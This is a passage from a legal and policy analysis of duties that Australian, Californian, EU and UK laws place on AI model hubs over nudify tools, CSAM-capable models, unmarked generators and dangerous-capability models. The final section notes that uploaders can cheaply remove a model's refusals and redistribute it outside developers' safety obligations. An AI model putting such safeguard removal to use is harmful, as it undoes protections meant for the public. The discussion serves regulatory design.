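A hub that learns of a breach must enforce these terms appropriately. If eSafety takes it to court for failing to do so, the hub must produce evidence of what it did. The hub must also take appropriate action when it learns that someone has used a model to make the prohibited material, even if the uploader broke no rule. This duty covers an ordinary image model whose maker never intended it for abuse. The standard gives limiting access to the model as an example of appropriate action, so the hub doesn't always have to delete the model.

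Other duties apply before the hub learns of a particular case. It must have systems that effectively deter and disrupt attempts to use the service for the prohibited material. It must also offer an easy way to complain, acknowledge complaints promptly, investigate them and tell the complainant the result. People can complain about pictures that a model on the site produced, even if the site never stored them.

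Hubs must hide a complainant's identity from other users unless the complainant expressly agrees otherwise. Hugging Face's reporting button, which makes reports public, seems hard to reconcile with this rule if the complainant's account name identifies her. A private form would solve the problem.

The standard uses the word "appropriate" throughout, which gives hubs a lot of discretion. What is appropriate depends on how serious the material is, how much a measure would reduce the risk, and whether the measure is proportionate given the service's size and reach. A small hobbyist site may therefore have to do less than Hugging Face.

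eSafety dropped several stricter duties after consulting companies and other groups. eSafety's *Fact sheet* (2024) explains that an earlier draft required hubs to report how many of their models people could foreseeably use to generate child sexual abuse or pro-terror material. Respondents said they couldn't identify those models. The final version asks only for the number of models that the hub has found to be breaking its terms. eSafety also removed duties to employ enough safety staff, to invest in better detection and to assess safety features before changing the service.

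These changes partly answer the objection that nobody can tell from a model's weights what people will do with it. Under the final standard, a hub mostly has to act on what it knows. But a hub that barely looks for problems will know of few, so it may report a misleadingly low number to eSafety.

The standard sets surprisingly light rules for demos hosted on model hubs. A company whose AI service can generate the most extreme sexual or violent material generally has to prevent it from producing child sexual exploitation material, test its models regularly and check users' requests for known signs of abuse. The standard excludes model hubs from this category of service, even if visitors can run a model on the hub's own site. A nudify website must therefore meet stricter rules than Hugging Face does for a demo with the same function, although Hugging Face could filter the demo or switch it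 off.

The standard also gives adults little protection. If someone finds a model that makes fake nudes of her, the hub's duties on child exploitation apply only if she is, or appears to be, under 18.

### Whether Australia's rules have worked

The standard took effect on 22 December 2024, and eSafety generally did not enforce it for the first six months. In November 2025, eSafety (2025) announced that Hugging Face had adopted the duty on uploaders after the regulator's warnings. The clause closely follows the standard's wording, so the company added something Australian law had already required for most of a year.

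eSafety can enforce the clause by seeking a penalty of up to A$49.5 million if Hugging Face learns that an uploader has ignored it but takes no appropriate action. eSafety had not announced such a penalty against the company when it published the change.

eSafety's *LOG 187 Document Set* (2026) lists the amended terms among the results of its work, alongside the suspension of nudify services in Australia. These are different sorts of result. When a nudify service blocks Australians, they can no longer reach it in the usual way. A new clause on a hub matters only if uploaders follow it or staff remove models because of it. As Stan reported in July 2026, eight months after the announcement, popular tools on Hugging Face would still undress a woman on request.

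Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the effect on hubs, such as how many models they removed or whether Australians made fewer illegal images. eSafety has had the power to collect some of this information since December 2025. It can require a hub to report how many models were in breach, how the hub found them and what it did about them. The hub has two months to answer, and eSafety can require a report only once a year for each service.

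Publishing those numbers would help, but a rise in removals from 50 models one year to 500 the next could mean either that a hub had more abusive models or that it had got better at finding them. A more useful test would be for independent researchers to take a fixed list of abusive models and check every few months how many remained on each hub. This would still miss models with meaningless names, but it would show whether hubs were acting on the obvious cases.

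### Australia's new duty of care

Australia is about to replace this system. Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care bill on 25 November 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026), the new duty takes effect in a year and replaces a patchwork of online codes. The September draft of the bill also repealed the power behind the industry standards, which include the rules for model hubs.

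Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026) describes Australia's draft duty as an obligation to provide users with a "safe online environment" as far as is reasonably practicable. The draft covered a broad category of internet services that includes model hubs. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reports that penalties will rise to 5% of global revenue and that the law aims to let Australians sue social media companies whose design or operation harms them.

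The change could make hubs do more. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* reports that a government review found the existing approach insufficient and recommended that services manage risks proactively. That resembles the duty eSafety dropped for hubs in 2024, because it is based on what people might do with a model instead of what the hub already knows.

It could also make hubs' duties less clear. The old standard explicitly covers model hubs and specifies what their terms must include, while a general duty leaves more to guidance and court decisions. A duty to keep *users* safe also suits hubs poorly, because the girl shown in a fake nude has probably never visited the site that supplied the model.

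Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* reports that eSafety can now issue removal and blocking notices for apps and websites that are predominantly designed or used to make fake nudes. Under the September draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), these notices went to app stores and search engines, which had 24 hours to remove an app or stop linking to a site. The draft didn't include model hubs among the recipients. A whole hub also wouldn't meet the "predominantly" test, because most activity on Hugging Face has nothing to do with nudity. A single demo page might, if a court accepted it as a separate website.

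### California's ban on unmarked generators

From 1 January 2027, California's AB 853 forbids a model hub to "knowingly make available" an AI generator that doesn't add the hidden disclosures the state requires. The text published by AGORA calls a hub a "GenAI hosting platform" and defines it as any website or app that lets Californians download a generator's source code or weights, whether or not they pay.

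AB 853 doesn't define "knowingly". In California criminal law, the word usually means knowing the relevant facts, not knowing that the act is illegal. If courts read AB 853 the same way, a hub would break the law by continuing to offer a generator after learning that its output carried no disclosure, even if the hub's lawyers thought the generator was exempt. A hub that had never checked would probably not be liable, and since AB 853 doesn't require hubs to test uploads, they may prefer not to.

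A hub could get the missing knowledge from a complaint, a published audit or the model's own page. If an uploader writes "watermark removed" in a model's title and somebody points this out to the hub, the hub would struggle to claim it didn't know.

The harder problem is that weights alone usually don't add a disclosure. Separate software normally writes the metadata, and people who run the model at home can skip that step. There are at least three ways to read the hub's duty:

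- If a generator has to add disclosures however people run it, hubs could offer almost no open-weight image models, because users can edit nearly all of them.
- If it only has to add them by default, a developer could comply by publishing the weights together with software that marks the output. Honest users would get marked pictures and dishonest ones would switch the marking off.
- If bare weights aren't a complete "system", the ban would mostly affect repositories that include a ready-to-run program. But the definition of a hub mentions weights specifically, which suggests that legislators wanted to cover them.

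The middle reading seems the most sensible. It would also encourage developers to train watermarks into their models. These are harder to remove than watermarks added by a line of code, although further training may still weaken them.

AB 853's wording is also flawed because its definition of an AI generator includes text models, while the required disclosures cover only images, video and audio. Read literally, the clause would stop hubs from offering any text-only model, because none adds the disclosures. A court would presumably apply the clause only to disclosures that the law requires.

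SB 1000, the September 2026 revision, made the hub clause more important by removing the threshold of a million monthly users, which extended the disclosure rules to many generators that hobbyists upload. Even a fine-tuned model with 40 downloads may have to mark its output, and its maker may be a student abroad who has never heard of the law.

Penalties for hubs look weak. The maximum is $5,000 per violation. For social networks, AI companies and camera makers, each day counts as a new violation, but the law leaves hubs out of that sentence. If each unmarked generator is one violation, a hub that knowingly offered 1,000 of them for a year would owe:

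1,000 × $5,000 = $5 million

With daily violations, the total would be $1.825 billion. The omission may be a drafting mistake or a deliberate concession. A court could also count each download as a violation, which would make the total much higher for a popular model.

A hub might avoid paying by relying on Section 230, which overrides conflicting state laws. The hub would argue that California was punishing it for distributing files that other people provided. The state could answer that it regulates the supply of a product, regardless of the product's content. Until a court decides, hubs can't be sure that the clause is enforceable.

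### The EU ban on nudify tools

The EU's ban on nudification apps took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, or that generates CSAM. Jarovsky quotes the new text, which sets out two ways a provider can break the ban.

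A provider breaks the ban by offering a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. A provider also breaks it if the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of the system, people can get that result without significant technical changes, and the system lacks reasonable safeguards that reliably prevent it. This second test doesn't depend on what the provider claims, so an image editor that undresses people on a plain request could break the ban even if its page mentions only holiday photos.

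For pictures of adults, the ban doesn't cover an edit that neither exposes more of a person's intimate parts nor changes the sexual activity shown. Editing a picture to put a woman in a bikini may therefore fall outside the ban, as it does under the Take It Down Act. Professional users break the ban only if they use a system in order to make the prohibited material. A teenager who uses one privately is not a "deployer" under the AI Act, so other laws have to cover what he does.

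A hub's responsibility under the AI Act depends mainly on the meaning of "placing on the market", which the Act defines as making a system or model available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. Normally, the person who does this is the developer who offers the system under their own name. On that reading, the uploader places a demo on the market and the hub only stores it. The Act also expressly preserves the DSA's immunity for hosts. The European Commission is accepting comments on draft guidelines on the ban until 8 January 2027, so its final view could differ.

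A hub would have a weaker defence for a tool it built or offered under its own brand. Demos that run on a hub's processors and appear in its list of recommended tools fall in between. A regulator could argue that the hub supplies the service together with the author, but the text doesn't clearly say so.

Even if a hub isn't a provider, the ban affects it indirectly. An unlawful nudify demo is presumably illegal content under the DSA, and a hub that leaves it online after receiving a clear complaint risks losing its immunity. The hub would then be liable only if some other law made it so. But the DSA separately requires hosts to handle complaints diligently, and a hub that routinely ignored them could be fined.

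Likeness models are less likely to be covered, because the ban concerns AI *systems*. The Commission doesn't regard a model on its own as a system, and an add-on of a few hundred megabytes that works only with another model is even less like one. The ban therefore works fairly well for hosted demos but badly for downloads. It is also harder to apply to hobbyists, since someone who shares a model for fun may not be acting commercially.

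The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. For Hugging Face, with revenue of roughly $150 million, 7% would be about $10.5 million, so its maximum fine would be €35 million if it counted as the provider. That is about a quarter of its annual revenue and a much stronger incentive than California's $5,000.

### British offences that cover the tool

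Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, makes it an offence to create, adapt, possess or supply an image generator made or adapted for producing CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence covers electronic files as well as programs, so it avoids the question of what counts as a system. It can apply to a set of weights or an add-on that does nothing until somebody loads it into other software.

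The test is still the purpose for which someone made or adapted the tool. An add-on trained on abuse images would clearly meet it, but a general image model that can produce CSAM because its developer was careless would not. The EU's foreseeability test goes further in this respect. Hosts that don't know what they are storing have a defence, so a hub's main legal risk again begins when someone tells it what it is hosting.

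A separate 2025 law makes it a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one. It does not punish the supplier of the model. In December 2025 the government said it would also ban creating and supplying nudify tools.

Hubs may have wider duties under the Online Safety Act 2023, which covers services that let users share content with each other. Uploading a model for other users to download appears to fit that description. If it does, a hub must assess the risk of illegal content on its site and take proportionate steps against it. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

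### No duty to screen for hacking or biological risk

Compared side by side, these laws cover a narrow range of harms.

| Law | Harm covered | What it asks of a hub | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Digital Services Act | Any illegal content | Handle complaints, and remove illegal content to keep immunity | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Australia: 2024 standard | Child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material | Bind uploaders to reduce risk, deter misuse and act on known cases | A$49.5 million |
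| California: AB 853 | AI content without disclosures | Not knowingly offer generators that omit them | $5,000 per violation |
| EU: AI Act ban | Intimate fakes and CSAM | Probably nothing directly, unless the hub is the provider | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| UK: Online Safety Act | Illegal content, including CSAM and terrorism | Assess and reduce risks, if the Act covers hubs | £18 million or 10% of revenue |

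None of these laws requires a hub to check whether a model can write a working cyberattack or help someone build a biological weapon. Australia's comes closest, because its definition of pro-terror material includes instructions for a terrorist act. If a hub learned that a terrorist had got such instructions from a model on its site, the hub would have to act. It wouldn't have to test the model beforehand, and an ordinary criminal's ransomware would probably not count as pro-terror material.

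Existing rules on dangerous capabilities apply to developers rather than model hubs. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act's code of practice lists cyberattacks and biological weapons among these risks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

People who remove a model's safeguards mostly avoid these duties. The European Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as a new provider if the change takes more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's refusals for about $4,400, which must be a tiny fraction of the model's training cost. An uploader can therefore remove a developer's legally required safeguards without taking on the developer's obligations, and the hub that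 distributes the result doesn't have those obligations either.

Proposals for hubs are less developed than those for developers. The monitoring standards that Narayanan and Kapoor favour would work only for demos, and Gorwa and Veale mainly want fair procedures. In September 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers of advanced AI submit to government testing before release. It doesn't address screening by hubs either.

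A workable duty would probably apply to original models instead of individual uploads. Altered versions mostly inherit their abilities from a small number of originals, and hubs already record which model a version came from. A government testing body could publish a list of open-weight models above a certain level of hacking or biological skill. Hubs would then have to restrict any version of a listed model that has had its safeguards removed, for example by giving it only to verified security researchers. This would require a few dozen expensive tests instead of 3 million, and a duty tied to a list might also be easier to reconcile with the EU's ban on general monitoring.

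Uploaders could hide a model's origin, although the structure of the weights often reveals it. Foreign hubs might ignore the list. Such a rule would also achieve little for a model like GLM-5.2, whose original safeguards barely hinder hackers. For those models, a government would have to decide whether hubs may offer the developer's own release, which would affect far more legitimate users.
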